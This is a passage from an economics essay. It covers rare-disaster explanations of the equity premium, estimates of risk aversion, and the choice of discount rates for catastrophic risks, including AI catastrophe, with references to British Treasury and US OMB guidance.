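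The predicted premium also depends heavily on a few wartime figures. At γ = 4, the ten falls of 45 percent or more account for about 85 percent of the disaster part of the premium, and Germany and Greece alone account for 37 percent. Barro and Ursúa later revised the German fall from 64 to 74 percent. That change alone raises the predicted premium from 5.4 to 8.5 percent and lowers the γ needed for a 7 percent premium from 4.3 to 3.8.

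The rate of time preference is even harder to infer. The premium does not depend on ρ, because ρ changes the returns on stocks and bills by the same amount. Barro assumed that ρ is 3 percent, a common value in research on saving. The return on bills depends on ρ, but it also depends on p. At γ = 4, matching the average American bill return of 1.5 percent requires ρ = 1 percent if p is 1.7 percent, and ρ = 5.2 percent if p is 2.5 percent. If wellbeing stayed constant, the whole future would be worth 100 years of present wellbeing in the first case and 19 years in the second.

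Changes in interest rates offer another way to test the theory. At γ = 4, raising p by one percentage point should lower the expected return on bills by about five points. Mehra and Prescott objected in a 1988 reply to Rietz that real interest rates had not moved this way. Fear of another depression probably faded after the Second World War, and fear of nuclear war was probably greater before the Cuban missile crisis than after it, but interest rates did not reflect either change.

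Barro doubts that the end of the war made a depression seem more likely. He also points out that a nuclear war would probably destroy the value of government debt, so a greater fear of it raises both p and q, which have opposite effects on the return on bills. As evidence for the theory, he shows that expected real interest rates in the United States fell during most major wars, from 6.3 percent in 1860 to −6.6 percent in 1864 and from 2.6 percent in 1914 to −5.7 percent in 1918. This is only moderate support, because nobody measured expected inflation at the time and he had to estimate it from past inflation. He acknowledges that patriotism and rationing may have encouraged saving in wartime, although he thinks the pattern is too widespread to be explained by such special causes.

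### Working backwards from returns to disasters

Robert Pindyck of MIT and Neng Wang of Columbia University reversed the procedure in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes* (2009). They wanted to know the risk of events such as nuclear terrorism or an engineered pandemic, for which there is no historical frequency, so they tried to infer the frequency and size of disasters from American economic and financial data for 1947 to 2008. The results below are from their October 2012 revision.

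In their model, shocks arrive at random, and each destroys part of the country's capital, which includes people's skills as well as buildings and machines. Capital also fluctuates a little all the time. The value of the stock market rises and falls in proportion to capital, so Pindyck and Wang can use three statistics of monthly stock returns to calculate how often shocks arrive, the average size of a shock, and the size of the ordinary fluctuations. The variance measures how much returns vary, the skewness shows whether large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis shows how common extreme months are.

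They then choose γ = 3.07, which produces the observed equity premium of 6.6 percent. They use preferences that separate γ from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, a measure of how readily people move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change. They can use the real return on bills, 0.8 percent, to identify either that elasticity or ρ, but not both, so they assume an elasticity of 1.5, which gives ρ = 5 percent.

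The calculation implies a shock about every 1.4 years, with an average loss of about 4 percent. The chance that a shock destroys at least a fraction L of capital is (1 − L)^23.17, so most shocks are small and severe ones are very rare.

Pindyck and Wang also estimate willingness to pay, defined as the highest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept to prevent any shock from causing a loss above a given size. The last column of the table compares the price of insurance against such losses with the average payout.

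| Size of loss | Chance per year of at least this loss | Chance within 50 years | Tax people would accept to prevent larger losses | Insurance price divided by average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 6.2 percent | 96 percent | 15.9 percent | 1.7 |
| 15 percent | 1.7 percent | 57 percent | 6.7 percent | 1.9 |
| 20 percent | 0.4 percent | 19 percent | 2.4 percent | 2.3 |
| 25 percent | 0.09 percent | 4.6 percent | 0.8 percent | 2.8 |
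| 30 percent | 0.02 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.2 percent | 3.5 |

People would pay 52 percent of consumption to prevent shocks of every size, and 6.7 percent to prevent only those above 15 percent. Willingness to pay falls quickly as the threshold rises because large losses are so unlikely in the model. The ratio in the last column rises because people are risk averse, so each dollar of insurance is worth more to them after a larger loss.

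Pindyck and Wang note that their results are close to estimates from the historical record, and their yearly probability of a loss of at least 15 percent matches Barro's 1.7 percent. But the estimates diverge for larger losses. In Barro's data, losses of at least 30 percent occurred at a rate of 0.7 percent a year, about 35 times the rate in the table. His record contains ten losses of at least 45 percent, while Pindyck and Wang's formula implies a single shock of that size in 1.4 million years. The comparison is not exact, because many of Barro's disasters built up over several years and the United States has been luckier than most countries. Even so, a formula fitted to calm decades probably understates the probability of the largest losses.

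The American data for 1947 to 2008 contain no sudden loss of 10 percent or more of capital. Pindyck and Wang argue that this is not a problem, since investors with accurate expectations would account for the risk anyway. That is a good argument for using the premium, which depends on what investors fear, but a weaker one for estimating the shocks themselves, because the variance, skewness and kurtosis describe returns that actually occurred. The probability of a 30 percent loss is therefore extrapolated from smaller losses and depends heavily on the assumed formula.

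Their value of γ is also weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophe. In their model, ordinary fluctuations alone produce a premium of γσ², and σ is 13.6 percent because they take it from stock prices. With γ = 3.07, this comes to 5.6 of the premium's 6.6 percentage points, so shocks of all sizes together contribute only one point. If there were no shocks and ordinary fluctuations accounted for all the variance of returns, γ would still be about 3.1. Barro gets a similar γ, but he uses the much smaller fluctuations in consumption and output and attributes almost the whole premium to disasters.

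An earlier version of the paper shows how much the results depend on the choice of data. In January 2011, Pindyck and Wang fitted the frequency and size of shocks to average returns, growth, investment and the value of companies, but not to the skewness and kurtosis of returns. They found that a shock arrives only about once in 67 years and destroys about 30 percent of capital on average. With the same type of size distribution, a loss of at least 30 percent is about 35 times as likely as in the later version. The two versions use much the same model, so the difference comes mostly from the statistics it has to match.

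### Survivors, slow disasters and recoveries

A premium calculated from American data may be too high because the United States was lucky. In a 1999 paper, Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann compared 39 stock markets and found that American share prices had grown by 4.3 percent a year after inflation since 1921, compared with a median of 0.8 percent in other countries. War or revolution had closed many of the other markets for a time. An investor in 1921 could not have known which country would do best, so American returns may overstate what investors expected.

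Barro replies that leaving disasters out of a sample has only a small effect on average returns. With p = 1.7 percent and an average fall of 29 percent, disasters cost stockholders about half a percentage point a year, before allowing for company debt. Once he allows for that debt and for losses on bills, a sample without disasters overstates the premium by 0.4 points. Disasters affect the premium mainly because investors fear them, whether or not any occur.

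This reply is convincing for disasters in which shareholders keep their property, but it does not cover cases like Russia in 1917, when they lost everything. A total loss once a century would reduce average returns by about one percentage point a year, and a record of only the surviving markets would not include it. But the estimate of γ would change only a little if the true premium were 5 or 6 percent instead of 7, because in Barro's calculations raising γ from 3 to 4 more than doubles the premium.

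Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh doubt that rare disasters explain the premium. In *Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2012), they kept the years in the historical data but allowed bad years to be more likely than their historical frequency. They then looked for the smallest change in the probabilities that would make the returns consistent with the theory. The premium still required a very high γ, even with data going back to 1890. They also found that if disasters were common enough to explain the premium with a low γ, a history like ours, with a large premium and few disasters, would be very unlikely.

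Much of this disagreement is about timing. If a country loses 40 percent of its consumption over five years, annual data show several bad years but no year with a 40 percent loss. In Barro's main model the fall is instantaneous, which makes it more frightening to investors. Branger, Kraft and Meinerding (2014), in *The Dynamics of Crises and the Equity Premium*, explain that real disasters are usually long periods in which moderate falls cluster. In their model, a drop in consumption can set off a longer crisis, so investors fear both the drop and the crisis that may follow.

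Barro checked whether duration matters by using model periods of several years. He also measured losses against trend growth, which makes them larger. With γ = 4 and before accounting for company debt, the larger losses alone raised the premium from 3.6 to 6.4 percent. Lengthening the period to five years then reduced it to 3.8 percent, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Recoveries make it harder to infer risk aversion because they can lower or raise the equity premium. *Disasters and Recoveries* (Gourio, 2008) shows that the direction depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. If the elasticity is high, people are willing to wait for the recovery, so stock prices fall less in the disaster and the premium is smaller. If it is low, people are eager to spend some of their future income now, so interest rates jump, stock prices fall further, and the premium can rise.

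Most disaster models assume a high elasticity of intertemporal substitution, partly because stocks would otherwise hold up too well when a disaster begins. Recoveries after disasters make the equity premium harder to explain. Nakamura and colleagues, whose model includes recoveries, need a γ of about 6 to match the premium.

### Evidence from volatility, options and forecasts

If the chance of disaster never changes, stock prices should be about as stable as the economy. In Barro's model, the standard deviation of stock returns is about 5 percent a year, but the actual figure is 23 percent. He suggested that investors' estimate of the chance of disaster rises and falls, and calculated that yearly changes with a standard deviation of about a third of a percentage point would be enough to explain the difference.

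But his model doesn't handle such changes well. When p rises permanently from 1.7 to 2.5 percent, the price of stocks nearly doubles relative to earnings, because people's greater desire to save outweighs their wish to move from stocks to bills. *Can Time-Varying Risk of Rare Disasters Explain Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?* (Wachter 2008) avoids this by separating risk aversion from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. In its model, p averages about 3.6 percent a year but varies, and stock prices fall when it rises. Investors can therefore suffer large losses from a rise in p even if no disaster happens. They demand a higher premium for bearing this additional risk, so a given premium requires a lower γ than in a model with constant p.

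Nobody can observe investors' estimate of p directly, but stock option prices provide some evidence. A put option lets its owner sell at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall in the market. If investors fear a collapse, options that pay only after a very large fall should be expensive. David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin studied these prices in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* (2011) and concluded that extreme losses are less likely than the international disaster record suggests.

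Later estimates differ widely. de Vries (2023), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, uses options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and finds that the worst 5 percent of returns account for 17 percent of the equity premium. That is more than three times their share of outcomes, but far less than in Barro's model, where disasters account for almost the whole premium. Tim Bollerslev and Viktor Todorov used options and five-minute price data and got a much higher estimate. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research service, they found that rare events add about 5 percentage points to the yearly premium, which would be most of it. The studies define extreme events differently, and a sudden stock market crash is not the same as an economic disaster.

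Options are also an imperfect test because most expire within a year or so, while a depression or war can last for several. Option prices can be used to calculate a lower limit for the equity premium, but in the model in *Looking for Risk* (Jung and Marin, 2026), a rise in disaster risk that increases the premium by one percentage point moves this limit by only a tenth of a point. Option prices that suggest little disaster risk are therefore only weak evidence that investors have stopped worrying about disasters.

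A more direct approach is to ask people what they expect. Every quarter, the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks American economic forecasters how likely various growth rates are. Naebi (2026) used their probabilities of very low growth as the disaster probability in three standard models, including Barro's. The predicted premium rose during crises but averaged only about 3.3 percent, roughly half the historical American average. Naebi calls the test a conservative upper bound and concludes that disaster risk alone is probably not enough to explain the premium.

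This result is a serious problem for the claim that disasters explain everything, but it changes the estimate of γ only modestly. In Barro's model, γ has to rise by less than 1 to double the premium. That increase still matters for valuing a catastrophe, because it makes the multiplier for a 90 percent loss about seven times as large. Forecasters also may not think like investors, since they are experts on next year's growth and many may give little thought to wars and revolutions.

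Maggiori, Ströbel and Giglio find that investors' beliefs differ greatly and persistently, and that age, wealth and other personal characteristics explain little of the difference. Investors who think a disaster is more likely also expect lower returns on stocks, which makes sense for an individual who believes the market has priced the risk too low. Because beliefs differ so much, the premium doesn't reflect a single disaster probability p, and the models' "representative investor" is a rough average of people who disagree.

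### Other explanations of the premium

Other explanations of the premium don't rely on disasters, and they imply very different values of γ. Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed in 2004 that investors fear small but long-lasting changes in the growth rate, which have large effects over decades. They used a γ of about 10. John Campbell and John Cochrane suggested in 1999 that people judge their consumption against the standard of living they are used to, so even a mild recession is painful. In their model, people behave as if γ were about 35 in ordinary times and are even more risk-averse in recessions.

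Both models were designed to fit the same kind of data as Barro's, so fit alone is not enough to determine which is right. The choice matters for catastrophic risks. An investor who pays a lot to avoid small recessions has not revealed how much worse a 90 percent loss would be. If γ were 35, the multiplier for such a loss would be 1 followed by 35 zeros, which is hard to believe. This suggests that the high risk aversion in these models should not be extended from small losses to large ones.

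Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought that investors might be responding to uncertainty about the economy itself. In *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (2007), he pointed out that investors don't know the true value of σ and must estimate it from limited data, so they must allow for the world being much more volatile than it has seemed. This gives extreme losses more weight than a bell curve would, even if no disaster has ever occurred. The extra weight raises the premium and lowers the safe rate, much as disasters do. On this view, the premium partly reflects how little investors know about extreme events, so it does not directly measure either γ or the true risk.

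Meyerheim, in *Rare Disasters, Tail Aversion, and Asset Pricing Puzzles*, keeps the disasters but adds a separate aversion to the worst outcomes, which gives them more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. The model can match average returns, volatility and a low safe rate. If people have such an aversion, a calculation like Barro's will wrongly attribute it to γ. This may not matter for valuing protection against similar disasters, because the premium reflects both kinds of aversion. But applying the same γ to something else, such as the benefits of faster growth, would include tail aversion where it should play no part.

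Because so many explanations fit the returns, some economists doubt that a disaster model's fit is good evidence for it. Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan compare the hidden part of such models to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but infer from its effects. In *Measuring "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models*, they measure how much a model's conclusions about the economy depend on asset prices rather than economic data. A rare-disaster model scores badly if its disasters are very rare and severe, because it is then hard to refute with economic data. Such a model can fit past returns very well and still predict new ones poorly.

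Estimates of γ based on the frequent, moderately severe disasters in the historical record are less open to this criticism, since other evidence can contradict them. They range from about 3 to 6. An estimate that depends on a disaster nobody has ever seen can't be checked this way, although such disasters are the ones people most want to evaluate.

The risk of extinction does not raise the equity premium. Other disasters raise it because bills sometimes keep their value when stocks do not, and because survivors need the money. If nobody survives, both assets are worthless. A constant chance of extinction reduces the value of future payments from stocks and bills in the same proportion, so it acts like a higher ρ and leaves the premium unchanged. Investors who thought extinction quite likely and investors who thought it impossible could therefore demand the same premium, and the premium would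 not measure how much either group would pay to prevent extinction.

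## Choosing a discount rate for catastrophic risk

Stock and bond prices leave the rate of time preference, ρ, largely undetermined, and they do not show what people would pay to prevent extinction. A government deciding how much to spend now to prevent a later AI catastrophe still has to choose a discount rate. Most of the arguments about that choice come from the economics of climate change, where prevention also has early costs and its largest benefits may come much later.

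### Market returns or ethical premises

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. He discounted future consumption at about 1.4 percent a year and called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Another economist, William Nordhaus, discounted it at about 5.5 percent and recommended a slower start. Both calculated their rates with the Ramsey rule, which adds ρ to the product of γ and the growth rate. Stern chose ρ = 0.1 percent and γ = 1, and expected growth of 1.3 percent. Nordhaus chose ρ = 1.5 percent and γ = 2, and expected growth of about 2 percent.

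Nordhaus picked his values so that the resulting rate would match the return on capital. He reasoned that preventing climate damage competes with other ways of helping future people. At 1.4 percent, it is worth spending 100 dollars today to prevent about 200 dollars of damage in 50 years. But 100 dollars invested at 5.5 percent would grow to about 1,450 dollars by then, enough to compensate people for the damage seven times over. Nordhaus also objected to experts substituting their own preferences for those the public reveals in markets.

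Stern started from the ethical position that a person's date of birth is no reason to give their wellbeing less weight. He agreed with Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Stern kept ρ above zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. He thought market returns could not settle the question because they mostly reflect people's choices about their own lifetimes.

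Critics replied that Stern's values have absurd consequences. Nordhaus imagined a problem that would make consumption 0.1 percent lower in every year from 2200 onwards. Under Stern's values, people today should give up as much as 56 percent of one year's world consumption to prevent it. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, calculated that in a simple economy where capital earns 4 percent, the same values would require people to save 97.5 percent of their income.

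Both results depend on γ as much as on ρ. If γ is 2 and ρ stays at 0.1 percent, the payment in Nordhaus's example falls from 56 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the saving rate in Dasgupta's falls to about 49 percent. A higher γ gives less weight to gains for people who will be richer than we are, so a planner can treat generations equally without impoverishing the present one. Raising γ has less effect on the weight given to extinction, which depends mainly on ρ.

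Nordhaus's argument about compensation is also weaker for catastrophes. A fund could compensate people for flood damage if the generations in between left the money alone, but it could not compensate anyone for extinction. It might also lose most of its value in a catastrophe that people survived.

Observed behaviour does not point to a single rate either. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which adults in experiments discounted the future at an average of 33 percent a year. Macroeconomic models, which economists fit to interest rates and investment, typically use about 5 percent.

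### Why stocks and bonds give different rates

Even an economist who accepts Nordhaus's approach must decide which market return to use. American stocks have returned 8.1 percent a year and Treasury bills 1.5 percent. A loss 50 years away would keep less than 2 percent of its weight at the stock rate and 47 percent at the bill rate.

Finance theory matches the return to the risk of the project:

project's discount rate = risk-free rate + β × equity premium

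where β (beta) measures how strongly the project's payoff rises and falls with the market. It is 1 for a project as risky as stocks and 0 for one whose payoff is unrelated to the economy. It is negative for a project that pays most in bad times.

Freeman and Groom (2026) applied this method for the British Treasury in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The Green Book is the government's manual for judging public spending. They put the British equity premium at about 5 percent and the β of an average public project at 0.4 to 0.5. After adjusting for the fact that governments face fewer taxes and other frictions than private investors, they estimated a risk premium of 1.9 percent from market evidence. Inflation-linked government bonds yielded about 2 percent after inflation in June 2026, so the market rate for an average public project would be about 3.9 percent, compared with about 7 percent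 for stocks.

They also calculated a risk-free rate from the Ramsey rule. With ρ = 0.5 percent, γ = 1.25 and growth of 1.5 percent, the rule gives 2.375 percent, from which they subtracted half a percentage point to allow for precautionary saving against rare disasters. The result, 1.875 percent, is so close to the bond yield that they recommended a risk-free rate of 2 percent. They think people often overstate the gap between the ethical and market approaches.

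The same description fits much of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus. Stern's 1.4 percent is close to the historical return on American bills, and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent is a return on risky capital. Martin Weitzman wrote in his review of Stern's work that it might be right for the wrong reasons. But two economists can agree on a rate for money and still disagree about how bad extinction would be. If wellbeing stays constant, the future is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing at Stern's ρ, 200 years at Freeman and Groom's, and 67 years at Nordhaus's.

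### The delay before a catastrophe and the length of the future lost

Discounting reduces the weight of a catastrophe according to how many years away it is, and it also determines how much all the years after it are worth. At a discount rate r, a loss t years away keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of its weight, and a constant flow of benefits that lasts forever is worth 1/r times its annual value. The table uses three rates: Stern's, the one the British Treasury used until October 2026, and one close to Nordhaus's.

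| Discount rate | Weight kept by a loss in 10 years | Weight kept by a loss in 50 years | Value of a constant flow for ever | Value of the same flow for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 percent | 87 percent | 50 percent | 71 years | 31 years |
| 3.5 percent | 70 percent | 17 percent | 29 years | 22 years |
| 5 percent | 61 percent | 8 percent | 20 years | 17 years |

The choice of discount rate matters much less for a catastrophe 10 years away than for one 50 years away. Lowering the rate from 5 percent to 1.4 percent raises the weight of the loss by 11 percent if the catastrophe is three years away and by 43 percent if it is 10 years away. At 50 years, the lower rate multiplies the weight by six.

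The length of the future matters more than the delay before extinction. Extinction in 10 years would end a flow worth 71 times its annual value at a discount rate of 1.4 percent and 20 times at 5 percent. Discounting for the 10-year delay reduces these multiples to 62 and 12, a fivefold difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by about as much, from 2 percent under slow progress to 10 percent under rapid progress.

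The last column shows how much of this comes from future generations. An average person alive today has roughly forty years left. Counting only those years gives a value between 17 and 31 years, so even large disagreements about discounting change the answer by less than a factor of two. The choice of rate has a large effect on a risk expected soon only if we count people not yet born.

For those who do count them, the assumed growth rate can matter as much as the discount rate. A flow that grows at rate g and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − g) years of its present level. Stern expected consumption to grow by 1.3 percent a year, so at his discount rate of 1.4 percent the whole future is worth 1,000 years of today's consumption, compared with 71 years if consumption stayed constant. An analyst who discounts a constant flow at Stern's rate therefore leaves out most of the value that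 Stern's assumptions give to the future.

### Protection that pays off when people are poor

A discount rate of 1.4 or 2 percent may still be too high for measures that help most in a disaster. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year, with ρ = 1 percent and γ = 2, and there is a 10 percent chance that a disaster halves consumption 10 years from now. The table compares three investments that pay out then.

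| Investment | Average payout | Value today | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the economy: 1 dollar normally, 50 cents in the disaster | 95 cents | 67 cents | 3.5 percent |
| Safe bond: 1 dollar in either case | 1 dollar | 79 cents | 2.4 percent |
| Protection: 1 dollar in the disaster only | 10 cents | 24 cents | −8.9 percent |

The protection is worth more than its average payout for the same reason that the insurance contract in the first section is. An official who discounted the protection at the bond's 2.4 percent would value it at 8 cents, a third of what it is worth.

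Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner built this reasoning into a climate model in their 2019 paper *Declining CO2 Price Paths*. They treated carbon dioxide in the atmosphere as an asset with a negative return. In their model, the damage might turn out to be mild or catastrophic, and society learns more about it over time and can adjust its policy. They used Epstein-Zin preferences, which separate risk aversion from attitudes to time.

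In their model, the best price on emissions starts high and is expected to fall, because cutting emissions is most valuable as insurance early on, when people know least about how bad the damage could be, and because new technology later makes cuts cheaper. Greater risk aversion raises the price, but in the many climate models that use a single γ for both risk and time, it can make early action look less worthwhile.

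Freeman and Groom recommend a modest version of the insurance argument for official use. For projects with "significant social insurance properties", such as pandemic preparedness or defences against the largest terrorist attacks, they would replace the usual risk premium of 1 percent with one of −0.5 percent. This would lower the discount rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent and raise the present value of a benefit in 30 years by 55 percent. Their adjustment is small partly because they use a γ of 1.25, which makes a unit of consumption worth 2.4 times as much to people who have lost half of theirs. At γ = 4, which is closer to the estimates from the equity premium, it would be worth 16 times as much.

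### When the danger comes with rapid growth

As the first section showed, growth can leave the survivors of a later disaster richer than people today, which weakens the insurance argument. This matters for AI because the systems that create the danger may also cause the growth.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI progress stalls and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. In the other, AI raises growth to 10 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that halves consumption. As before, ρ is 1 percent and γ is 2. If the disaster would come in 10 years, protection against it should be discounted at 7.1 percent, below the safe rate of 9.6 percent. If it would come in 20 years, protection should be discounted at 14.1 percent, above the safe rate of 8.2 percent.

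The switch comes after about 12 years. By year 20, the survivors of the disaster would have 3.7 times today's consumption, while people in the future without rapid growth would have 1.5 times today's level.

Simon Dietz, Christian Gollier and Louise Kessler reported a similar effect for climate change in *The Climate Beta* (2018). A severe climate response makes people poorer and gives emissions cuts a negative β. But rapid economic growth also increases climate damage, because there is more to damage, and this raises β. They concluded that the growth effect dominates and that β is close to 1 for about the next century. A higher β does not always make prevention less valuable, because the growth that raises the discount rate also raises expected damage.

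The insurance argument holds again if the disaster is severe enough. If the AI disaster in year 20 destroyed 90 percent of consumption instead of half, survivors would be about a quarter poorer than people today. The appropriate discount rate for protection would then be −2 percent, while the safe rate would be 6.6 percent. Using average consumption could also undervalue protection. If a small group owned most of the gains from AI, the majority might be poor when the disaster came, and help for them would be worth more.

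The insurance argument for spending on AI safety is therefore strongest for disasters that come before the gains from AI or that destroy those gains. The argument for preventing extinction depends instead on the value of the future that extinction would end.

### Uncertainty about future rates

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be a century from now. Weitzman showed in 1998 that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant dates. An analyst should average the weights that different rates would give to a future benefit, and for distant dates the high rates contribute almost nothing to that average.

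Suppose that the true rate is either 1 or 5 percent, with equal chances, and will stay the same for ever.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1 percent | Weight at 5 percent | Average weight | Constant rate that gives this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent | 61 percent | 76 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 100 | 37 percent | 0.7 percent | 19 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 200 | 14 percent | 0.005 percent | 7 percent | 1.3 percent |

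At the average rate of 3 percent, a benefit 100 years away would get a weight of 5 percent, about a quarter of the correct value. Weitzman later asked more than 2,000 economists what rate they would use for climate policy. Their answers averaged about 4 percent but varied widely. He calculated that this variation justified a rate that starts at 4 percent and falls towards zero for benefits more than 300 years away.

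Gollier, an economist at Toulouse, noticed in 2004 that the same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion if one asks what a dollar invested today will be worth in the future, instead of what a future dollar is worth today. In the example, a dollar invested for 100 years grows to 2.70 dollars at 1 percent and 148 dollars at 5 percent. The average is 76 dollars, which corresponds to a constant rate of 4.3 percent. A project would have to beat that return, so the appropriate rate seems to rise with time.

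Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in a joint paper in 2010. Neither calculation accounts for how rich people will be in each case. A dollar matters less in a future where investments have done well and people are rich than in one where returns have been poor. Once the analyst values each dollar by what it adds to wellbeing, both methods give the same answer. If the uncertainty is long-lasting, the discount rate declines towards its lowest possible value.

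If good and bad years simply alternated, they would largely cancel out over a century and the discount rate would hardly fall. Using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, Freeman and Groom found too little persistence in ordinary fluctuations to produce a large decline. The case for lower rates depends on the possibility that growth will settle at a different level for a long time, which they estimate lowers the risk-free rate by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years.

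Declining rates hardly change the weight of a catastrophe expected soon. In the example, a loss in 10 years keeps 76 percent of its weight, compared with 74 percent at a constant 3 percent. Declining rates have a larger effect on the value of the future that extinction would end. A constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth 60 times its yearly amount on average, compared with 33 times at a constant 3 percent.

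AI widens the range of possible growth rates, which should strengthen Weitzman's argument. But the slow-growth futures, which receive most of the weight at distant dates, may be the ones in which AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average discount factor by the average risk ignores this correlation. It is safer to calculate the discounted loss in each future and then average the results.

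### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Even someone who gives equal weight to every generation has one reason to discount future wellbeing: there may be nobody alive to experience it. If the hazard rate of extinction is h per year, the chance that humanity survives for t years is about e^(−ht). Multiplying wellbeing in each year by that chance has the same effect as adding h to ρ.

Stern chose a rate of 0.1 percent to account for the risk of extinction. That rate implies a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century, but Stern did not derive it from data on extinction.

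HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, in force until October 2026, included 1 percent for "catastrophic risk" in the British discount rate of 3.5 percent. The other 2.5 percent came from ρ = 0.5 percent, γ = 1 and growth of 2 percent. The Treasury used the 1 percent to cover extinction risk, natural disasters that could disrupt a project, and the tendency of projects to yield less when the economy does badly. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century. Freeman and Groom point out that the Treasury didn't specify how much of the 1 percent was for each risk. They would keep the 1 percent but treat all of it as a premium for the riskiness of an average project.

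According to HM Treasury, a high value for catastrophic risk means that society should consume more in the near term. Growiec and Prettner extend this reasoning with a model in which each person faces a yearly risk of dying and humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction. Selfish people discount for both risks equally, since either would end their own consumption. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves discount less for their own death, because their children will live on. In a population of constant size, births fully offset individual deaths, so extinction is their only remaining reason to discount.

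They conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They call this a paradox and suggest that it helps explain why societies spend so little on reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and climate change.

The model has a fixed hazard rate, h, that spending cannot reduce, so it does not test this conclusion directly, but a simple calculation does. If wellbeing is constant, the future is worth 1/(ρ + h) years of present wellbeing. The table shows the gain from permanently lowering h when ρ is 1 percent.

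| Yearly extinction risk (h) | Value of the future | Gain from removing 0.1 percentage points | Gain from cutting the risk by a tenth | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 91 years | 9.1 years | 0.8 years | 9.1 years |
| 1 percent | 50 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 50 years |
| 5 percent | 17 years | 0.3 years | 1.5 years | 83 years |

The third column supports Growiec and Prettner. When the risk is high, removing a small fixed amount of it achieves little, because the remaining risk will probably cause a catastrophe soon anyway. The last column contradicts them, since removing the whole risk is worth more the larger it is. The gain from cutting the risk by a tenth grows with the risk until h equals ρ, then shrinks. Whether a higher risk weakens the case for prevention therefore depends on how much of the risk prevention can remove.

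The result also depends on the risk lasting forever. Many people who worry about AI expect a dangerous period while the technology develops, followed by either a catastrophe or much greater safety. Suppose the chance of extinction during this period is 10 percent and the future after it is worth 100 years of present wellbeing. Lowering the chance to 9 percent is worth one year. Lowering it from 50 to 49 percent is also worth one year, so a higher risk does not reduce the value of prevention.

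Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe a measure will lower the risk. These people could then approve the measure and revise their estimate of the danger downwards. But every serious proposal to prevent extinction aims to lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the spending the paradox is supposed to discourage.

Their argument is more convincing for investments that take a long time to work. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, humanity would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving for 10 years, so a safety programme that needed a decade to produce results would lose two-fifths of its value before it began to help. This favours measures that work quickly. It also weakens the case for long-term investments unrelated to preventing extinction, such as a railway that will take 50 years to repay its cost.

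Including extinction risk in the discount rate can also lead an analyst to count the same risk twice. This happens when the analyst estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe separately and then discounts at a rate that already includes it. The extra discounting makes the future look less valuable and so understates the benefit of prevention. The discount rate should include only the extinction risks that the policy would leave unchanged.

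### Official rates in Britain and the United States

Britain lowered its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent in the autumn of 2026, after Freeman and Groom's review. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. They also agreed to review the rate every five years.

The United States has moved in the other direction. From 2003, federal guidance known as Circular A-4 told agencies to analyse regulations at both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate reflects how people trade present for future consumption, and the higher one reflects the return on private investment. In 2023, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced both with 2 percent, falling to 1.1 percent for effects in the distant future. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that OMB withdrew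 the new version in February 2025 and restored the one from 2003. President Trump had required the change in an executive order, which EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes. OMB also publishes separate rates each year, but these are for leases and cost-effectiveness studies and do not apply to regulations (OMB 2026).

| Official or proposed rate | Rate for the first 30 years | Value today of 100 dollars or pounds in 30 years |
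|---|---|---|
| Britain, until October 2026 | 3.5 percent | 36 |
| Britain, new main rate | 3 percent | 41 |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal for social insurance | 1.5 percent | 64 |
| United States, 2023 version, withdrawn | 2 percent | 55 |
| United States, 2003 version, lower rate | 3 percent | 41 |
| United States, 2003 version, higher rate | 7 percent | 13 |

An American agency that wanted to regulate AI to prevent a disaster 30 years away would therefore report two values for the same benefit, one three times the other. If the disaster were 10 years away, the values would be 74 and 51 dollars for every 100 dollars of damage prevented. For a near-term risk, even the gap between the official rates of 3 and 7 percent matters less than most disagreements about the probability of the disaster.

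The choice among official rates matters most at long horizons. Freeman and Groom propose rates that decline after 30 and 75 years. Under their schedules, a benefit a century away would keep 8 percent of its value in an ordinary project and 34 percent in a social insurance project. They advise against using a standard rate for effects more than 125 years away, because small errors in the rate compound until they dominate the result. They give the same advice for projects large enough to change the economy's growth rate. In both cases they recommend that officials analyse the effects on wellbeing directly, which requires an explicit decision about how much the wellbeing of future people should count.

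## Long-term interest rates as evidence of expected AI catastrophe

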